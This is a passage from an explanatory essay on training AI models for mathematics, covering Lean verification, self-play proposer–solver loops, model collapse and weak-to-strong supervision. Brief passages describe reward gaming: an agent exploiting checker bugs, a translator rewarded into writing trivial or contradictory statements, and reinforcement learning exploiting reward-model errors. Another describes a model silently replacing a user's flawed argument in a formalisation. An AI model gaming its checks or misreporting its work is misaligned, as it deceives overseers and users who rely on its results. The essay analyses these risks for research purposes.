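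However, Lean code alone doesn't mean that a paper's main result has been checked. Buzzard counted about 290 theorems that came with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining tests would fail. But in mid-November there were still many results on which nobody had run all of those tests.

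Even less is public about this model's training. OpenAI and the press describe it only as an internal model, so outsiders can't tell how much of its ability comes from formal proof, human papers, expert contractors or other rewards.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper containing the argument.

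The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved exactly matched Mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

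Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checking the Lean proof himself at the University of Waterloo. The theorems include the Riemann hypothesis for the zeta function and a generalized version for a wider family of functions. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proofs used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on.

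Lean spared mathematicians the slow reading that a human-written proof released the same day required. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes that proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading for months. Within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Alpöge's proof was many times longer, but the community used Lean to certify it in a day without understanding it.

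Alpöge is an expert number theorist and had guided Claude for months, according to the Quanta report that Torres summarises. Most results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, not of what the model could have done alone. The model was internal, and little is publicly known about its training data, including whether it contained Lean proofs.

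All this is strong evidence that formal proof can replace the referee in checking whether a new result is correct, but weaker evidence that it provided the training data behind these models. AlphaProof shows that such training works, and leading AI companies have good reason to use it. But their models could also have gained much of their ability through other rewards and learned Lean as a programming language.

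### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Lean can't tell whether a theorem is the one its author had in mind. Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean will accept it as a meaningful statement, although no valid proof of it can exist.

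Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous, because the faulty statement can still be proved. In a discussion (Bailey and Polu, 2022), Bolton Bailey noticed that a formal version of an algebra problem in OpenAI's announcement had an f where it needed a g. Stanislas Polu, replying for the project, agreed that the typo made the problem much easier, though the proof was valid for the faulty statement. He explained that student contractors had written these statements and naturally made mistakes.

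Assumptions can cause the same trouble. If a mistranslated problem assumes that a number is both greater than 3 and less than 2, a model can prove any conclusion, because no such number exists. A few such problems mostly waste computing time. But if a developer rewarded a translation model whenever another model proved its statements, the translation model would learn to write easy or contradictory ones. Its reward therefore needs to depend on whether the statement preserves the original problem's meaning, which the kernel can't check.

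How hard a formal statement is for a person to check depends on the definitions behind it. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state because Mathlib already defines the zeta function, and experts had vetted the statement before Alpöge released a proof. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof ran to thousands of pages, depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

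He adds that by far the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a theorem that people already believe, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the statement false. A proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the statement weaker, and it is less reassuring for a conjecture that nobody is sure about.

People can write formal statements before a model tries to prove them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, contains 7,559 research-level statements in Lean, 1,642 of which are open conjectures. Whoever formalizes a conjecture has to understand it but doesn't have to be able to settle it. Once the conjecture is formalized correctly, a program can check every attempted proof. The collection is intended as a test, but developers could build similar ones for training.

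Even a perfect translation keeps any flaws in the original question. The official Navier–Stokes problem lets the solver apply an external force to the fluid, and OpenAI's proof depends on a carefully designed one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts cared about the version without a force. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could never solve that version. OpenAI's proof met the official criteria, but the mathematician Luis Silvestre said that the main problem remained open. Alpöge and Buckmaster did not produce a proof for the version without a force until November, with heavy use of AI and again with a Lean formalization.

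### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Readers may also assume that a Lean check covers the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why this can be wrong. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong and would be negative at x = 0. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true and Lean accepted the proof, but the argument the user had written was still wrong.

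They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point, the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker, and its calculation is slightly different. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments.

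Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, but they say the written argument still needs ordinary peer review. If a developer collects written proofs as training data and keeps those whose Lean translations pass, some will contain errors that the translator fixed without saying so. The Lean proofs are safer to learn from. To use the written ones, the developer would have to check that each step in the text corresponds to a step in the code, which is much harder than checking the code.

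### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says people found very few serious bugs in Lean for many years, but the number spiked briefly in 2026 as AI models got better at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has seen no agent do this unless someone asked it to.

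A training run would strain the kernel more than ordinary use does. A developer might run the kernel millions of times, and as with flawed tests, training would reinforce an exploit most strongly on the hardest problems. The usual protection is to run several checkers, which are unlikely to share the same bug, and the Lean community now has 36 to compare. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. The Lean and Mathlib communities used con-leche and another formally verified checker on the Riemann proof. The correctness proofs assume standard set theory, so doubts about Lean's own logic no longer matter much.

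Checking an enormous proof also takes more than a fraction of a second. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Using that much hardware is reasonable for a famous theorem, but a model couldn't practically learn from thousands of attempts of that size. It would have to learn from much shorter proofs, or from the smaller claims that make up a long one.

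### A proof that nobody can read

Besides checking that a proof is correct, a referee normally judges whether the ideas are new and asks the author to explain them better. The Riemann proof had no readable explanation. Its written version was about 60,000 pages, far too long for anyone to read, and Alpöge said that most of the material was probably unnecessary. His announcement had given the length as more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke.

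Rubinstein reports that five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. The compact edition passed six kernels in a five-hour run.

The rewriting also matters for training data. The Riemann and Fermat proofs together contain about 30 million lines of checked Lean, many times more than Mathlib, so formal proof is no longer scarce. But a model that imitated the original Riemann proof would learn to write hundreds of lines where one might be enough. Developers can prefer shorter proofs, since a program can easily count lines, although short proofs aren't always easy to understand.

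Rubinstein has also been working with Claude, Codex and Gemini on a guide to the proof. The second draft, from 22 November, is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in classical language. It doesn't yet prove any of the thirteen outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those proofs.

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, the UCLA mathematician and Fields Medalist Terence Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He argued that a solution would have little direct practical effect, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work. On this view, much of the value of a famous problem comes from what mathematicians learn while solving it, and they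 may learn little if AI solves it before they have developed the ideas themselves.

Tao isn't against using AI in mathematics. In October, he proposed an experiment in using AI to enhance people's understanding of mathematics rather than substitute for it (Tao, 2026, *An experimental AI-math challenge*). In November, he ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The Euler result came first because it had a human-readable proof. The Navier–Stokes proof without an external force had a clear strategy but still needed a professionally written version. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last, and Tao expected digesting it to take some time, but he noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

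Other mathematicians worry about the effects on Mathlib, the library that everyone shares. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but oppose doing it as quickly as possible. They expect a careless effort to waste resources at best, and more likely to do lasting damage. Mathlib's value depends on definitions that experts have checked and that work well together. Millions of lines of correct but badly organised code could make it harder for people and models to build on earlier work.

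## Can a model write its own training problems?

People still write or choose most of the problems that models train on, even when a program checks the answers. If a model keeps improving, most of these problems will eventually be too easy for it. It could then write its own, as AlphaProof did when it couldn't solve an olympiad question. Since 2017, programs have learned to play board games without human examples.

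### What AlphaGo Zero had

Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules alone. It began by placing stones at random. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using a neural network that gave each possible next move a probability p and forecast the result as a number v between −1 and +1. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce

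(z − v)² − Σ π · log p,

plus a small term that discourages large weights. Here z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and π is how strongly the simulations favoured each move. The network therefore learned to reach at a glance the conclusions that had taken 1,600 simulations, which made the next round of simulations better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. As *SPADE* (2026) recounts, AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi, again with no human data.

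Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent of the right strength, one that was always exactly as good as it was. A beginner who plays only champions, by contrast, loses every game and can't tell which moves were better than others. The rules of Go also determine the winner with certainty, and applying them to a finished game is no harder when the players are superhuman.

A language model solving algebra problems has no opponent, so someone has to pick problems of the right difficulty and know the answers. A model that writes its own problems may also produce ones that are ambiguous, impossible or pointless, flaws that a legal game of Go can't have.

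### The proposer and the solver

Most self-play for language models gives the model two roles. A proposer writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. Some researchers use two separate copies of the model, and others train one copy to do both. A typical round has five steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. A filter discards any that are malformed or uncheckable. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) calls this the data gate.
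3. The solver makes several attempts at each remaining problem, often 8 or 10.
4. A verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.
5. The proposer gets a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded, so it learns to write problems of a useful difficulty.

As the solver improves, the old problems become too easy and earn the proposer little reward, so it has to write harder ones. If all goes well, this produces a self-generated curriculum that stays at the solver's level, as AlphaGo Zero's opponent did.

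### Why half right is a good difficulty

Suppose the solver gets a problem right with probability p and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is p. A correct attempt is 1 − p above the average and a wrong one is p below it, so the variance of the reward is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that most existing methods learn nothing from questions at either extreme.

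Group relative policy optimization weights each attempt by the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the solver's success rate is p, the average size of this weight is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.6 at 10% and 0.2 at 1%. A solver therefore learns a fair amount from problems it usually fails, but very little from those it almost always fails.

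Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, cite a related result. The distance between the current solver and the best one it could become is at least

p(1 − p) / (2β²),

where β is a setting that controls how much randomness training preserves. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The bound guarantees the most room for improvement at one half. It is only a minimum, though, and doesn't rule out more room on harder problems.

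Their proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which also peaks at one half. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, instead use 1 − p, with no reward if the solver always fails or always succeeds. The two formulas favour quite different problems:

| Solver's success rate | Variance of the reward | Proposer's reward in *R-Zero* | Proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
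| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7/8 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say their reward favours moderate difficulty, but it actually pays most for problems the solver can barely solve.

Neither formula measures whether a problem is worth solving. If the proposer asked for the result of a coin toss, the solver would be right half the time forever and learn nothing. An ambiguous question that the solver reads one way half the time would look just as useful.

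### Where the verdict comes from

Nobody has written an answer key for problems that a model has just invented. Zhao and colleagues got theirs by running code. Their proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program reverses a word and adds its length, so that "cat" becomes "tac3". By hiding a different part each time, the system can create three kinds of problem:

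- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that produces the output "tac3"
- write the program from some examples and a short description

Python can check all three kinds. For the second, it accepts any input that produces the right output, and for the third, it runs the solver's program on examples the solver wasn't given. It also runs each proposed program twice and discards it if the outputs differ. This catches many programs that depend on chance, although one that simulates a fair coin toss would pass half the time.

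The proposer can therefore write problems it couldn't solve. Suppose its program multiplies two numbers but returns 0 unless both are whole numbers greater than 1, and the input is a pair of large primes. Python computes the product immediately, but a solver asked to find an input that gives that product has to factor it. Python can check the answer reliably however skilled the solver is, just as the rules of Go determined the winner of AlphaGo Zero's games at any level of play.

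The researchers started the system with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. The smallest model seemed to level off within 200 training steps, while the others kept improving.

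"Zero data" describes only this training stage, since the base models had already learned from human text and code. They were also Qwen models, some of which can score higher in mathematics even when trained with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points it gained from training on human-selected problems. The Llama version occasionally wrote reasoning that the researchers found concerning, and they called for more work on safety.

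R-Zero has no outside check. Its solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The system keeps the question only if three to seven of the answers match that label. Over three rounds, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose by 6.5 to 7.4 points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Qwen3-8B-Base went from 48.6 to 53.7, but it reached 52.1 with questions from a proposer that hadn't been trained to write them. About two-thirds of the larger model's gain therefore came from practising on self-written questions, and the rest from learning to write better ones.

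When the problems are theorems, Lean can check the proofs. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trained a model both to propose new theorems and to prove them. The model starts from a theorem it has already proved and writes a related one, which *Bourbaki* (2025) describes as just beyond its current ability. A false theorem can't earn a reward because no proof of it would pass Lean's check. STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method.

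Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, judged the proposer by whether its problems helped the solver with other, harder problems. They collected competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 of its attempts. One copy of the model, the proposer, wrote sets of 64 questions with answers. Another copy, the solver, trained on each set for ten steps and then tried some of the hard problems. The proposer's reward was the improvement in the solver's score. The proposer never saw the hard problems, and nobody checked its answers.

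After up to 200 rounds of teacher training, the researchers had collected at most a few hundred useful questions. They trained a fresh student on these and half of the hard problems, then tested it on the other half. On problems from one competition set, its pass@32 was about 19%, compared with 9.6% for a student trained on hard problems alone. Giving the second student four times as many attempts per problem added only 2.8 points. The teacher's questions provided about 75% of the benefit of 6,750 human-written questions.

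According to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63% of the teacher's questions made mathematical sense, but only about a third had a fully correct answer. A teacher rewarded for writing moderately difficult questions got 55% of its answers right, but its questions were less useful and much more alike. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a stuck model, coherent and varied questions matter more than correct answers. Their result is more persuasive because they used a Llama model, and meaningless rewards mostly don't improve Llama models.

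Learning to write useful questions didn't make the teacher better at solving the hard problems itself. If these two abilities are separate in larger models too, a model might write intermediate questions that lead towards a problem no expert can solve. But the hard problems in this experiment were school competition problems with known answers, and the teacher's reward depended on those answers. For an unsolved problem, a developer would need another way to check the student's attempts, such as Lean.

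### Why the loops stall

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a common pattern in which scores rise quickly, then training becomes unstable and collapses after a few rounds. R-Zero is the best-documented example. Huang and colleagues compared their usual two-model system with one in which a single model played both roles, using Google's Gemini to judge the labels:

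| Round | Two models: score | Two models: labels correct | One model: score | One model: labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Both systems still scored above the untrained model's 42.6 after four rounds, but they were getting worse. In a separate check of the first three rounds, GPT-4o judged 79%, 69% and 63% of the labels correct. Both judges found that the share of correct labels fell, though their percentages differed.

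R-Zero's choice of questions probably contributes to the problem. It keeps questions on which the solver's answers vary, because training on them should help the most, but a majority vote is also least reliable on those questions. Suppose that out of eight attempts, four give 12, three give the correct answer of 15, and one gives 9. The label is 12, so each attempt that answered 12 gets a push of +1 and each correct attempt gets −1. Training then makes the mistake more common, and so more likely to win the next vote. *CoVerRL* calls this the consensus trap.

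Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline, though. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%.

Lean protects against wrong labels, but problems can still be contrived. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a proposer for far longer than earlier studies had and rewarded it only for difficulty. Fewer than 10% of the original theorems had a conclusion of the form "A or B". Among the proposer's theorems, the share rose to over 80%, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. Adding more alternatives to a theorem can make it confusing without making it deeper. The solver had more problems to learn from than before, but they helped it less with the original problems.

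The loop can stop if the problems lose variety. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's theorems tend to cluster around a few topics even when it starts from varied ones. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. A set of 128 questions from the untrained teacher scored about 35. Training the teacher to maximise student progress barely changed the score, but training it to write moderately difficult questions reduced the score to 11.

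The solver can lose variety too. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, a solver trained with one common method began to give nearly the same answer every time it tried a given problem. It then solved almost every problem either every time or never, so the proposer received no reward and stopped learning.

### Model collapse

Huang and colleagues suspect that R-Zero may also suffer from model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow when models train repeatedly on model output. They haven't shown that this is the cause.

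In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can later generations trained the same way. This is especially harmful at the limits of expert knowledge, because few people write about the newest ideas.

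Developers don't have to throw away the original data, however. In Shumailov and colleagues' own experiment, keeping 10% of it greatly reduced the damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds

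1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its original size. They found the same contrast in language models and in models of images and molecules.

Keeping human data prevents the decline but doesn't help a model surpass the people who wrote it. Filtering the model's output might, because a verifier that rejects bad answers adds information the model didn't have. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) tested filtering on finding the eigenvalues of matrices and on summarising news. Training on unfiltered output made the models worse, but selecting the output with a verifier, even an imperfect one, could prevent this.

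### How much can a model learn from its own judgement?

In R-Zero, the verifier is the solver itself. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a more general formula for the generation–verification gap, which also covers cases where a different model does the checking. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers. Let f[w] be the same model after reweighting, so that answers rated highly by a verifier g become more likely. The gap is

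gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 24 correct and 14 wrong ones pass, so 63% of the accepted answers are correct. The gap between that and the model's original 30% is 33 percentage points. The gap is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate.

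If training the model on the accepted answers loses at most ε of their quality, then the improvement in one round is at least

gap(f, g) − ε.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the example, the model gained 33 of a possible 70 points, so the relative gap is about 47%.

The effect of a second round depends on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. If its errors are new each time, the second round raises accuracy from 63% to about 87%. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the retrained model produces only answers that the verifier accepts. A second check then rejects nothing, so the gap is zero and the model stays at 63%.

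Song and colleagues' experiments came closer to the second case. When they repeated the process, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, whatever the size of the model, and the answers became less varied. Large models had an advantage at the start. With some ways of checking, the relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the model, while the smallest models mostly had no positive gap. When one model checked another's answers, the gap was larger with a stronger verifier and smaller with a stronger generator.

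These experiments used fixed sets of questions. New questions can give a model more to learn, which may be why R-Zero's larger models improved for longer than its smaller ones. But a model that makes the same mistake on the new questions still can't correct it by voting.

Improving the verifier during training should help. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to judge its own solutions. It solved problems about as well as a model trained to solve them, while writing about a quarter as much. But training the judge required reference answers. CoVerRL trains its judge on the model's own majority votes instead, then uses it to remove mistakes that the vote missed. Its developers report that this keeps the rewards accurate throughout training.

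### Keeping a loop going

Bailey and colleagues kept theirs going for 200 rounds. They started with 3,323 formal problems, from school to undergraduate level, and a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained on Lean proofs. For each problem the solver hadn't yet solved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored how relevant and clearly stated the new problem was. The proposer's reward was

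(difficulty score) × (Guide's score),

so a contrived problem earned little even if it was hard.

Ordinary reinforcement learning solved none of 1,346 of the problems in 4 million attempts. The new method solved almost 10% of these after 8 million. The model trained with it also eventually solved more of the full set than a model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts per problem. By then, though, the smaller model had made 6.3 million attempts, including those at invented problems, or about 1,900 for every original problem.

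The proposer's connection to the unsolved problems mattered most. With neither that connection nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing only the Guide lowered the estimated share of problems the method would eventually solve from 67.1% to 65.5%, a drop barely larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. When Bailey and colleagues used a fixed model to write problem variants, as AlphaProof had, the solver could soon solve everything that model tended to write.

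People still provided much of the direction. They chose the target problems, and during a long trial run the researchers read generated problems and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they found a new kind of flaw. The Guide itself didn't learn, but Bailey and colleagues expect it would need to on the hardest problems, because the most useful intermediate problems change as the solver improves.

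Other systems use human material more directly. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small set of human-written problems to R-Zero. The proposer gets a few of them as examples, and the solver trains on a mixture of human-written and proposer-written problems of medium difficulty. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes another system, SPICE, that takes its questions and answers from existing documents. This makes the answers more reliable than those chosen by a vote, but limits them to what someone has already written down.

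*CompassPlay* (2026) calculates how training on an invented problem would change the solver's weights, then compares this with the change from training on a fixed set of human problems with known solutions. The more closely the directions of the two changes match, the higher the proposer's reward. Sundaram and colleagues had to train and test a student to find out whether a set of questions helped, while this method can estimate the value of each question without extra training runs. The quality of the estimate depends on the reference problems. If they are much easier than the problems the developer cares about, the proposer may learn to write problems that are too easy.

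Proposers also need pressure to write new problems. *MagicBeanStalk* found that models asked for new versions of a problem tended to write easy paraphrases. It asks for harder versions and discards those that even its weakest model solves too often. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores a simulated environment and combines small tasks into longer ones. The solver earns a reward for each part it completes, so it can still learn when it fails the full task.

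Loops can also run without a program to check the answers. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train a judge alongside the proposer and solver. They train it on pairs of answers, assuming that one is better because of how the model produced it. For example, they prefer an answer that the solver built up from smaller parts to one it wrote in a single go. This avoids training the judge on its own scores, but the assumption will sometimes be wrong.

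In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) ask when such a loop could continue indefinitely. They model theorems as a network in which related theorems are linked, and the proposer as moving at random between linked theorems. If the network is well enough connected, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. Those theorems may not be interesting, so they also propose a measure of diversity to steer the proposer away from contrived ones. It is unclear how closely real mathematics and real models fit these assumptions.

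In January 2026, Sundaram and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as a thought experiment. They imagined that a model trained on all of mathematics might already have the ingredients of a proof, and that the hard part would be finding the right sequence of intermediate theorems to learn from. Alpöge and Claude completed a proof ten months later, but outsiders don't know whether Claude had ever trained on problems it wrote itself.

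## Can weaker supervisors teach a stronger model?

Lean can check a proof at any level of difficulty, and Python can test many programs, but someone first has to state the task in code. Much expert work doesn't fit that form. Once a model surpasses the experts at such work, any person or older AI system supervising it is worse at the task than the model. A weaker supervisor can't demonstrate better work than the model already does, but it may still help if the model has picked up a skill elsewhere in its training and only needs to learn when to use it.

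### A small model labels, a large model learns

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples. It made mistakes.
2. They trained the large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
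3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the ceiling, showed how well the student could have done.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 50%. A student that copied all of the supervisor's mistakes would also score 60%, for a PGR of 0%. When a student outperforms its supervisor, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization.

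The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Over 20% even with the weakest supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
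| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

The preference task is the most relevant to training data, because a reward model in RLHF performs the same task. Weak supervision also worked worst on it. The extra training raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points but left most of the gap unclosed.

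Whether a student outperforms its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Random mistakes largely cancel out, as they do when experts vote. But if the supervisor rejects every solution that uses a particular technique, the student can easily learn that rule, and the labels contain no evidence that it is wrong.

The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying on language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students, training with the added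 term did slightly worse than ordinary training.

Later theory supports the emphasis on disagreement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them.

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement between the two is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This bound depends heavily on its assumptions, since a student can also disagree by making new mistakes. The paper also finds that the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate, that its confidence in its labels has to match their reliability, and that too much training on those labels does harm.

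### Where the comparison with people fails

Burns and colleagues name two main ways their setup differs from people supervising a superhuman model, and both probably make the results look too good.

Models learn from human text, so a future model will be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people supervise it, it could learn to give the answer a person would give, including any mistakes. The large models in the experiment had not been trained to predict small models in this way, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

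The other difference is that the large models had probably seen tasks much like the test tasks, done at a human level, because people discuss ethics, sentiment and simple science all over the web. No text shows anyone doing a task at a superhuman level. A model might acquire such a skill indirectly, as it could learn the orbit of Mars from Brahe's tables, but a skill learned that way may be harder to draw out. In one small test of this, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a much better vision model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student did far better than AlexNet.

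They also stopped at measuring how accurate their reward models were, without testing whether reinforcement learning would exploit the remaining errors.

The copying problem could affect training at the limits of expert knowledge. Suppose doctors in the early 1980s had labelled statements about stomach ulcers as true or false. A student could fit those labels by learning either which statements were true or which ones doctors believed. The second rule would fit the labels better, because it also explains the doctors' mistakes.

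### AI agents do the research

In 2026, AI agents did much better than human researchers on a version of the same problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The task, much like the ChatGPT one, was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000.

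One of the agents' methods estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, then combines its label with the student's own view using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student initially gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the chance that A is better becomes

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%,

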